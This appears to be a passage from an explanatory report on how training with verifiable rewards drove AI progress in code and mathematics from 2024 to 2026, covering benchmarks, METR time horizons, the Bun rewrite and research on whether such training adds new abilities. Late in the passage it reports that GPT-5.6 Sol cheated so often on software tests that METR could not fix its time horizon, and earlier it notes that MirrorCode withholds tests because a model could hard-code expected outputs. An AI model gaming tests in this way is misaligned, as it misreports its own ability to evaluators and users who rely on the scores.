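Computer use rates fairly well in the table. A program can easily check whether an order went through or a tax form was submitted. Yet in June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel observed in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that AI had improved much more slowly at operating ordinary software than at code and mathematics. He gives no figures for the lag. His explanation is that a task must be "grindable" as well as verifiable, meaning many copies of the model can attempt it in parallel, in a simulator that behaves the same way each time and can be reset.

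Many agents can easily attempt the same coding task under identical conditions. A developer removes a feature from a software project and puts the project in a container, a self-contained package that any machine can run. A thousand agents can then try to write the missing feature, each in its own copy. They could not practise the same purchase on Amazon this way, because the company would detect the bots and shut them out. Even if it let them in, one agent might find an item in stock and the next find it sold out, and such differences in luck distort GRPO's comparison of attempts.

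Developers can build imitations of Gmail, Slack and other common applications and train models on those. Dwarkesh considers this labour-intensive now, but he expects that it will become easy once AI can write faithful copies itself, and that computer use will then improve quickly. He also attributes the lag partly to pre-training data, which contains far less high-quality material combining images with text than text alone, and partly to video, which fills the context window (the amount of material a model can take in at once) much faster than text does. Because these causes could also explain the slow progress in computer use, that progress is consistent with his condition but doesn't prove it.

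His argument is stronger for work that nobody can copy. Starting a company, winning a court case or running an election campaign involves other people, who won't repeat the same events so that an agent can try a different first step. The result may take months or years and comes only once, so it is hard to tell which of the agent's actions produced it. People do learn from such experiences, because they need far fewer examples than today's training methods. A method that learned as much from one attempt as GRPO learns from thousands would make repeatability much less important.

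Karpathy had described a similar requirement in *Verifiability* in November 2025. For an AI to practise a task, he writes, the environment has to be resettable (the AI can start again), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automated process scores each attempt). He compares this with the computing of the 1980s, when the best guide to whether a job could be automated was whether somebody could write down the steps, as they could for bookkeeping. With AI, the best guide is whether a program can verify the result, even if nobody can write down the steps that lead to it. When a program can't verify the result, he expects progress to depend on weaker means such as imitation, or on skills carrying over from other training.

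The largest scientific questions also lack resets and quick checks. In another essay, Dwarkesh argues that AI won't be especially good at scientific breakthroughs just because science is verifiable. Ancient Athenians rejected the idea that the Earth moves around the Sun partly because they couldn't see the slight yearly shift in nearby stars that it implied. Friedrich Bessel first measured that shift in 1838. Copernicus published his Sun-centred theory in 1543, and by Dwarkesh's account it predicted the positions of planets less accurately than the older Earth-centred one. A checker that scored theories on the data of 1543 would therefore have given the Earth-centred theory the higher score.

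A failed prediction doesn't always show that a theory is wrong either. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Urbain Le Verrier proposed an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune in 1846 almost exactly where he had predicted. Mercury strayed too, and astronomers proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, by the same reasoning. Vulcan didn't exist, and in 1915 Einstein's general relativity explained Mercury's orbit. Nobody could have known beforehand which proposal would succeed. These examples concern large theories, but much scientific work consists of smaller questions with quick answers, such as which of a thousand simulated molecules binds best, and Dwarkesh's history gives no reason to think that AI would learn slowly there.

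### Testing its own work

Developers use checkers in training, but a model can also use one while working on a task, if one is available. With code it can run the tests, and with a formal proof it can call the Lean kernel, repeatedly if needed, before it submits an answer. Contest mathematics usually offers no such checker. Kim points out in *Rethinking Verifiability* that without the stored answer, judging a bare result is almost as hard as solving the problem. A model can reread its reasoning and go back when a step looks wrong, but it then relies on its own judgement.

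Wei considers AlphaEvolve, a Google system, perhaps the best public example of how much a quick check can help with a single problem. The system proposes solutions, scores them with a program and uses the scores to guide its next proposals. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a given size. When a problem is unsolved and valuable, a good answer to it is enough, even though a model that did well on only one problem would count as a failure in ordinary machine learning.

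The benefit of checking while working grows quickly with the length of a task. Take again the agent that gets each action right with probability $p = 0.9$ and cannot recover from a mistake. Its chance of finishing drops below one half at seven actions. Now let it test every action, and suppose that the test passes all correct actions, catches a fraction $c$ of the mistakes, and lets the agent redo anything that fails. The probability that an accepted action is wrong is then

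$$e = \frac{(1-p)(1-c)}{p + (1-p)(1-c)}.$$

If the test catches 90% of mistakes, $e$ is about 1.1%, and the agent has an even chance of completing a task of about 63 actions. If the test catches 99%, that length rises to about 620 actions. Real agents tend to repeat their mistakes, so a second try helps less than this calculation assumes, but the calculation still shows how a good test lets the same model manage much longer tasks.

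Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), by Ryan Greenblatt, describes how an AI can use tests to make progress on large software engineering (SWE) tasks. The AI writes a set of tests for the program it has to build, then works through the failures for as long as its budget allows. Several AIs can write tests separately, or improve them along the way, so that one bad test doesn't spoil the project. Poor decisions do less damage than in work that is harder to check, because the next run of the tests often reveals them.

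Greenblatt concludes that easy checks help both when a company trains a model and when the model works on a task. He thinks AI does far better on tasks where it can check its own work than on tasks only the developer can check. He expects a much smaller gap between tasks only the developer can check and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. If he is right, the training signal may contribute less to AI's success on large programming projects than AI's ability to check its own work.

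Contest problems and formal proofs are equally easy to mark in training, but after training the checker remains available only for formal proofs. The same kernel can supply the reward, guide the model's corrections and determine whether the proof is released. A model confined to formal proof would therefore work where it can correct itself most effectively.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Greenblatt estimates that the horizon is around 20 times longer on software tasks that take few resources to check and need no new ideas than on METR's tasks. He had expected a factor of about 4, and he considers a factor well above 100 plausible. As of 1 March 2026, he put the horizon on such tasks between a month and several years, if the AI may spend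 about as much as a human would cost.

The range is wide because Greenblatt's estimate rests on a few projects and his own judgement of the results. He set up a system of agents and gave it two software projects that he thought would each take people 3 to 30 years. It completed what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. One result came close to or beat a commercial product in some respects, but had bugs and missing features. The other was impressive but mostly worse than the best free program of its type. The code quality was low in both. He does not say what the projects were, so nobody else can repeat the test.

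Greenblatt also spent an hour or two writing guidance for the AI, and had to remind the agents of their priorities and tell them to continue when they stopped too early. He expects a far shorter horizon at 90% reliability, with hours or days more likely than months. The factor of 20 doesn't isolate the effect of checking, because METR's tasks differ in other ways, including how well an agent can build up a solution piece by piece. Greenblatt also tried a task that was easy to check but did require good ideas, which was to improve something already well optimised. The AI made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, and spent most of its time on small adjustments.

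### Bun and MirrorCode

The rewriting of Bun, a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript, is a well-documented case of the same kind. Its main code was 535,496 lines in the language Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes how he had AI agents translate this code into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many kinds of memory error. The work took 11 days in May 2026, with up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude running at once.

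At its peak the system wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and at first none of the code worked. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the writing took about two days and that fixing some 1,600 compiler errors took another 12 hours. Bun's existing test suite was in TypeScript, so it could test the Rust version exactly as it had tested the Zig version. On one platform it made 1,386,826 individual checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23, and a few days later every test passed on all six platforms.

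Before the agents started, Sumner spent three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns. He then watched their output for most of the 11 days. When something went wrong, he changed the agents' instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code, with instructions to look for reasons it would fail. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at normal prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. He is not a neutral judge of the result, because he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used a Claude model that was not yet on sale.

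The test suite also missed some faults. Sumner lists 19 known ones that the translation introduced, all since repaired. One came from an instruction that ran in the debug build but that the Rust compiler removed from the release build. That is few faults for a program of this size, but translation is close to the ideal case for an agent with a checker, because the old program shows what the new one should do in nearly every case.

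*MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research organisation Epoch AI built with METR, works on a similar principle. A model has to rebuild one of 25 programs without seeing its source code. The model can read the documentation and run the original on any input, so it can always check its own version against the original. It can also run part of the official test set while it works. Epoch AI withholds 34% of the tests on average, because a model that had seen them all could store the expected outputs in a table. The original program is absent during scoring, and a solution counts only if it passes every test.

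Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which strictly counts as a failure, but Epoch AI regards the result as nearly perfect. On one of the largest tasks, a model worked for 19 days without human help, at a cost of $2,600. By July 2026 the best score was 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* adds that every model still failed on the most complex programs, so a precise check and a large budget were not enough for those.

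MirrorCode measures a skill close to one that could make computer use easier to practise. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, takes the results as a sign that AI agents may learn to recreate things they can only observe from outside. An agent that could recreate a shopping site this way would provide the resettable copy that Dwarkesh describes. However, MirrorCode's programs all run from typed commands, and recreating a site full of buttons and images would be a different problem.

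A checker helps more with some kinds of repeated work than others. Epoch AI has models repeatedly play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, to see whether they learn from their mistakes, and reports little evidence so far that they do. One likely reason is that a player who loses must work out which of many moves was bad, whereas a failed code test shows the input and the incorrect output.

### Text, money and the choices of laboratories

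Code and mathematics have other advantages that could explain their lead. Reinforcement learning needs a base model that sometimes succeeds, and the enormous amount of source code and worked mathematics on the web helps provide one. Karpathy gives chess as an example of what training on text alone can do. OpenAI's models became much better at chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and he attributes this largely to a decision to add chess games to the pre-training data.

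But abundant text cannot be the whole explanation. The web contains far more ordinary prose than contest mathematics, yet essay writing has not had a comparable run of measured gains. MirrorCode also provides some evidence. Its programs are open source, so models have probably seen the code, but they rebuilt several programs that they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on some that they did seem to have memorised. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation may have contributed to the results but did not dominate them. On the current leaderboard, models write each program in two languages, generally Go, which is widely used, and Ada, which has much less text to learn from. A large gap between the results in the two languages would suggest that the amount of text matters even when the checker is the same.

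Commercial demand is another possible explanation for the fast progress in code and mathematics. Companies pay well for software, and Karpathy says that laboratories build more training environments for economically valuable work. This helps to explain why code received more attention than other tasks that a program can check. Demand is a weaker explanation for contest mathematics, which has few buyers, and for law and consulting, where customers spend a great deal but models have had less to train on.

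Laboratories also choose what to train for, so a checkable task can still be neglected. For a long time models miscounted the letters in "strawberry", although a single line of code can count them. Models read tokens, not letters, which made the task harder than it looks. Karpathy says this has since been patched. Another of his examples is a model that can restructure 100,000 lines of code but advises someone to walk to a car wash 50 metres away. He now attributes the unevenness of AI to a combination of whether a task is verifiable and whether "labs care".

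These explanations are hard to separate because how easily a task can be checked influences whether a laboratory chooses to work on it. DeepSeek's R1 gained much less on real software bugs than on contest mathematics, and DeepSeek blamed slow checks. The two benchmarks use different scales, so the sizes of the gains aren't strictly comparable. Still, the speed of checking explains the difference better than the supply of text or commercial demand does, because software has plenty of text and more commercial value than contest problems, and both results came from the same laboratory. Text does seem to be needed before this training can start, and demand helps decide which checkable tasks get investment.

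Part of the lead could also come from how people measure it. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025), a post on Windows on Theory, describes a "benchmark bias" in which models do much better on well-defined tasks with clear measures of success than on messy work outside the laboratory. The post states with certainty that messiness lowers performance at any given time, but leaves open whether it also changes the rate of progress. Benchmarks need a quick and reliable way to mark answers for the same reasons that training does, so if a model improved as much at essays as at contest problems, researchers would have a harder time showing the improvement in essays.

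## What this training added to AI models from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024. Two years later, the company was publishing hundreds of claimed proofs of open research problems, and AI agents could finish programming tasks that take a skilled person days. RLVR accounts for part of this advance, but its share is hard to establish because models also began to reason for longer, developers built better base models, and agents got better tools over the same period.

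### From contest problems to open questions

OpenAI reported in its launch post for o1, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), that the model scored 74% on that year's AIME with one attempt per problem. Researchers soon needed harder tests, such as FrontierMath, which Epoch AI had commissioned and whose problems take experts hours or days. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best score on FrontierMath rose from about 10% at the start of 2025 to about 25% that October.

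Models took longer to do well on Tier 4, the hardest part of the set. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best model solved about 5% of it in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% in September 2026. Between those dates, Epoch AI corrected the problems and cut their number from 50 to 43, so the two scores are only roughly comparable. But a few faulty problems could not explain a rise this large.

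Unlike FrontierMath, whose answers a program can check, the International Mathematical Olympiad asks for written proofs that people have to read. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of its six problems, enough for a gold medal. Alexander Wei, who worked on OpenAI's entry, said at the time that progress on such proofs required going beyond clear-cut verifiable rewards. OpenAI did not publish its method, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its result came from RLVR as this report defines it.

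An early claim about AI in research mathematics was wrong. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, corrected him. "Open" on the site meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed.

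The claims of autumn 2026 were much larger. On 8 September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. OpenAI said the model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

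On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that an average result used as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in theoretical computer science. A success rate can't be calculated from these numbers, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant and several manuscripts may belong to one result. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has asked the company to publish the failures too.

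Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that, according to the repository, about 42% of the main results have a formalisation in Lean. Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries most about those not checked in Lean. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because all three depended on an argument with a sign error. It revised 14 others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) adds that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field, and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. An independent advisory group of mathematicians, which OpenAI had consulted about the release, has not endorsed the findings.

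Someone still has to check whether a Lean proof proves what the manuscript claims. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues compared the Lean code for Navier–Stokes with the paper and found that it doesn't correspond to the paper's argument. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. Lean may therefore have accepted a correct proof while mathematicians were studying a different one.

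OpenAI announced three further results on 26 October. It released the model's output for two of them: a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjectured limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain kind of problem. The third is a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework underlying particle physics, exists as a mathematical object. OpenAI is withholding the proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

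About two fifths of the October results have a Lean proof, though their statements still need to be checked. Even these results alone go well beyond school contest problems. Epoch AI's *AI in math* describes a cleaner test, FrontierMath Erdős, which is a set of 68 significant problems that were open as of August 2026. Bloom chose the problems, and each is stated in Lean before any model starts, so a model's developer cannot choose the problems or the wording of the theorems.

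### From small repairs to a week of programming

The longest-running public series of coding scores comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs and feature requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 33% in August 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 scored 49.2% in January 2025. By their developers' own measurements, GPT-5 reached 74.9% in August 2025 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80.9% that November. In February 2026 OpenAI recommended retiring the benchmark after an audit found faulty tests and signs that models had been trained on some of the problems.

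METR's time horizon covers longer tasks. METR has people and models attempt the same tasks, then fits a curve to each model's results. If $t$ is the time that a skilled person needs, the curve has the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the probability is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. It measures the difficulty of a task. The model itself usually works several times faster than the person.

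The figures below for GPT-4 through Claude Opus 4.5, except o1, are estimates that METR published in January 2026, shortly before it corrected an error in its method. The figures for o1 and Claude Opus 4.6 also come from METR, as cited by Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
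| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The intervals widen towards the end because METR was running out of tasks that the models failed. Of the 228 tasks in the suite, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the times for the rest. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours are unreliable. Claude Mythos Preview reached that range in spring 2026. In June, METR (2026) could not settle on a figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. The Decoder's *OpenAI's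 new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports estimates from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counts the cheating.

METR published a new version of its task suite on 20 November 2026, with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about one working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. These figures come secondhand through two news outlets, but they fit the earlier trend.

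Estimates from work inside an AI laboratory are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the share of its researchers' tasks that its agents can complete on their own rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Succeeding slightly less than half the time on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, compared with the week on METR's chart. The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that METR's benchmark badly overstates what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. Still, both of OpenAI's success rates at least doubled in seven months. The two measures both show rapid improvement and disagree mainly about the level, which isn't surprising because METR built most of its original tasks to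 be self-contained and automatically scored.

### Separating the training from everything else

Growth in the time horizon sped up at about the time reasoning models appeared. METR's January estimates give a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on these estimates, suggests that developers sped up this growth by scaling up reinforcement learning from a very small base. They could multiply it many times over while it still used little compute compared with pre-training. The post predicts a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizeable part of the compute budget. If the doubling time of 3.6 months is right, the slowdown had not come by November 2026.

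Before 2025, Ryan Greenblatt thought it plausible that much larger reinforcement-learning runs would push the time horizon to eight hours by August 2025, but they did not. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) calculates a doubling time of around 135 days for 2025, using METR's older task suite, compared with 185 days for 2024. He describes this as somewhat faster than before, without any very large jumps. This is evidence against the idea that each large increase in this training brings a leap in ability, but it is compatible with RLVR having raised the steady rate of progress.

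RLVR and longer reasoning arrived together, so timing doesn't show how much each contributed. OpenAI reported in its launch post that o1's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and also with more time to think. Extra computing at run time also helped when it was used to generate many answers. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's AIME score from 74% to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93%. *METR Time Horizons* mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's view that extra computing at run time is the main driver of recent progress.

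It may not be possible to divide the credit between RLVR and the extra computation models use when answering, because the gain depends on both. RLVR itself produced R1-Zero's long reasoning. GPT-4o, which lacked this training, gained little from voting among 64 answers, and an 88-hour run on one problem is useful only to a model that can make progress for that long. A reasoning model would also lose much of its advantage if the length of its reasoning were tightly limited.

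The tools around the model seem to matter less, at least on METR's tasks. When METR changed its evaluation software, it ran five models on the same tasks under the old and new systems. The horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes and that of GPT-4o fell from 9.2 to 6.0, both changes of about a third. The other three models' horizons changed less. By contrast, the horizon grew about ninetyfold from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5. Both evaluation systems were general-purpose, however, so these results don't show how much tools built for a particular job would add.

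Better starting models matter a great deal. In September 2026, the company Cognition released SWE-2, a coding model made by applying further reinforcement learning to Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives scores for K3, SWE-2, and Cognition's previous model, SWE-1.7, which started from a model about a third the size of K3.

| Benchmark | SWE-1.7 | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 |
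|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 42.0% | 44.2% | 50.0% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 37.7% | 68.5% | 73.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 81.5% | 88.3% | 92.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 7.6% | 21.5% | 27.3% |

Cognition's training added between 4.5 and 5.8 points on each benchmark. On DeepSWE, K3 was already 30.8 points ahead of SWE-1.7 before Cognition trained it further. On FrontierCode, K3 started 2.2 points ahead, and the training added 5.8. These are the company's own measurements. K3 had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning for coding, so its 30.8-point lead reflects both pre-training and earlier RLVR, and Cognition's gains show what another round could add to such a model.

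They may also understate what the round achieved. Cognition's reward was

$$R = S - \lambda_e C,$$

where $S$ is 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failure, $C$ is the attempt's cost, and $\lambda_e$ sets the penalty for each of the model's effort levels. Part of the training therefore went into succeeding more cheaply. At its medium setting SWE-2 outscored SWE-1.7 on FrontierCode with 58% fewer turns and at 81% lower cost. On Terminal-Bench 4, though, it remained far behind GPT-6 Astra, which scored 57.9%.

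The cleanest before-and-after comparison is still R1-Zero's rise from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME, because the model had no other fine-tuning in between. The gain includes the effect of longer reasoning, and AIME problems are the kind of task that suits this training best.

By 2026, AI models may also have been improving faster because AI had begun to help with the research itself. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, and 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarises the results. METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It ruled out extra computing power as the cause and attributes about 80% of the speed-up to the company's use of its own AI in research. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, so outsiders have to take it largely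 on trust.

### What laboratories disclose about compute

Developers publish few figures on how much computing they use for reinforcement learning, and most of those are ratios. DeepSeek, the most open of them, reported about 147,000 hours of processor time for R1, including R1-Zero, at a cost of about $294,000. Training DeepSeek-V3, R1's base model, had taken about 2.8 million hours on the same type of chip, so turning the base model into a reasoning model took roughly 5% as much processor time. The company said in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that its budget for training after pre-training had passed 10% of the pre-training cost.

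OpenAI's *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (2025) reports a further tenfold increase in training compute for reinforcement learning in developing o3, but gives no starting figure. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had run reinforcement learning at the scale of pre-training. Cognition says it tripled its number of training environments for SWE-2, but gives no total for compute. OpenAI has disclosed neither the name nor the training compute of the model behind the October manuscripts.

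This limited evidence suggests that the compute used for reinforcement learning rose quickly from a few per cent of pre-training compute to a comparable amount, at least at one company. It also helps to explain why the early gains seemed to take so little compute. Bengio and colleagues observed in October 2025 that the improvements since January had come largely without larger training runs. A laboratory that already devotes half its training budget to reinforcement learning can at most double that share. Any growth beyond that has to come from a bigger budget or better methods.

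### New abilities or better odds

RLVR may teach a model new ways of solving problems, or it may only make the model more reliable at what its base model could already do now and then. In the second case, the base model limits what the training can achieve. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which is true using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is $1 - (1-p)^k$.

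Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves each in 2% of its attempts. After training, the model solves the first in 90% of its attempts and never solves the second.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 45% |
| 10 | 18% | 50% |
| 35 | 51% | 50% |
| 256 | 99% | 50% |

With one attempt, the trained model looks more than twenty times better. With 35 or more attempts, the base model is ahead, because it can solve both problems and the trained model can solve only one. GRPO can produce this pattern. If training reinforces a method that works on the first problem, it also makes that method more likely on the second, where it fails. Correct answers to the second problem then become so rare that nearly every group of attempts contains none, and training can't restore the method that used to work there.

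Yue and colleagues found this crossing in every area they tested. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other groups had trained by RLVR, on six sets of mathematics problems. The trained models scored higher at $k = 1$, in one comparison by nearly 30 points, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at $k = 128$. The pattern was the same for code and for problems with images, although the starting model in those comparisons had usually already been fine-tuned.

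A base model that tries a mathematics problem often enough might reach the right number by luck. To test for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models could solve. The base model had at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25 grade-school problems. On the AIME, the base model had one for 5 of 6 problems and the trained model for 4 of 6. Luck is a much less likely explanation for success in code, where a program has to pass all its tests.

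Two other findings support their interpretation. The base model could also solve nearly all the AIME problems that the trained model could. And in their own training run, the score with one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems while pass@256 kept falling. Six algorithms, including GRPO and PPO, gave similar results. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning, did raise scores above the base model's at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR sharpens existing abilities and narrows their range. They leave open whether much longer training, or training agents over many turns, would change this.

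Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) dispute the measure in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They count an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. By that stricter standard, the trained model stayed ahead of its base model on recent AIME problems up to 1,024 attempts. On their account, many of the base model's late successes were lucky. But another language model judged the reasoning, because there were too many attempts to check by hand, and its mistakes could favour the trained model's tidier prose. Yue's hand checks avoid that risk but cover only a few problems.

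For *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA tested longer training by running a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems from mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. To keep the model exploring, they retained the drift penalty but regularly replaced the reference model with a newer copy of the model being trained. On many tasks, the trained model beat the starting model however many attempts each was allowed, and it solved some logic puzzles that the starting model never did. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics benchmarks where the starting model was already strong, the range of solvable problems stayed the same or shrank, as Yue and colleagues would predict.

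Both sides may be right about different tasks. A model trained on an enormous amount of contest mathematics can already use most of the useful methods, so further training can do little more than improve how it chooses among them. The model has more to learn from an unfamiliar type of puzzle, but Yue's experiments mainly test familiar types of problem.

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao, Shuyue Stella Li and colleagues showed that a model's mathematics score can rise even when its training rewards are wrong or random. Training with correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a set of 500 competition problems by 29.1 points. Rewarding only wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the model can't have learned any from them. It already had a habit of writing out its reasoning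 as computer code, and it was more accurate when it did. Training made this habit more common whatever the reward. The team attributes the effect of random rewards to GRPO's clip, which tends to strengthen whatever the model already does often. Llama and OLMo models, which lacked the habit, gained little or nothing from most of the false rewards.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues suspected that Qwen2.5 had memorized these problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), they showed the model the first 60% of each one, and in more than half the cases it completed the text exactly. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which it couldn't have seen, it improved steadily only when the rewards were correct. So models do learn something from correct rewards, but a Qwen model's gain on an old benchmark is poor evidence of it. This also weakens Yue and colleagues' result for mathematics, because most of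 the base models they used there belong to the same family and may have owed some of their late successes to memory. Their result for code is more reliable because it rests partly on contest problems from August 2024 to January 2025, which are less likely to be in the pre-training text.

Studies from 2026 have not settled the matter. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disagrees with Yue and colleagues in its title, and credits the gain in reasoning capacity to a curriculum, a planned order of training tasks. Zhu and colleagues' finding that RLVR makes only a compact change to a model fits Yue's view better, though a compact change might still be enough to combine old skills in a new way.

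Whether training added an ability also depends on what counts as one. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts, so the base model's limit depends on how many attempts one allows. Those attempts are useful only if there is a way to pick out the right one. The Lean kernel can check formal proofs, so a user could run a base model 256 times and keep whatever passes. In that case, the trained model's narrower range of solvable problems is a real loss. For a contest problem without a stored answer, one right solution among 256 is of little use, and the trained model's 90% success rate is much more useful.

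On long tasks, the distinction between reliability and ability nearly disappears. An agent that cannot recover from a mistake and succeeds at 90% of its actions has about a one in 1.4 billion chance of finishing a task of 200 actions. If training raises its success rate per action to 99%, that chance rises to 13%, even though the agent has learned nothing that it couldn't already do nine times out of ten.

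## Whether code and mathematics advanced faster than other work

People who call AI strongest in code and mathematics may mean that models are better at this work than at other work, or that models are improving at it faster. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the other.

Time horizons make the difference easy to see. If a horizon starts at $h_0$ and doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months it is

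$$h(t) = h_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}.$$

Suppose models have a horizon of 100 minutes in software and 2 minutes in operating a desktop computer, and both horizons double every four months. Both grow at the same rate, so software stays ahead by a factor of 50. Computer use reaches 100 minutes only after $4 \times \log_2 50 \approx 23$ months. Someone who tested the models on a single day would find the factor of 50 but could not tell whether the gap was widening.

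If RLVR explains why AI is ahead in code and mathematics, progress in those fields should have sped up relative to other fields since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. AI could already have been better at code and mathematics before then because of the text used in pre-training.

### The speed-up that came with reasoning models

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, looks for a change of pace in four measures of progress:

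- the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index that it built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code.

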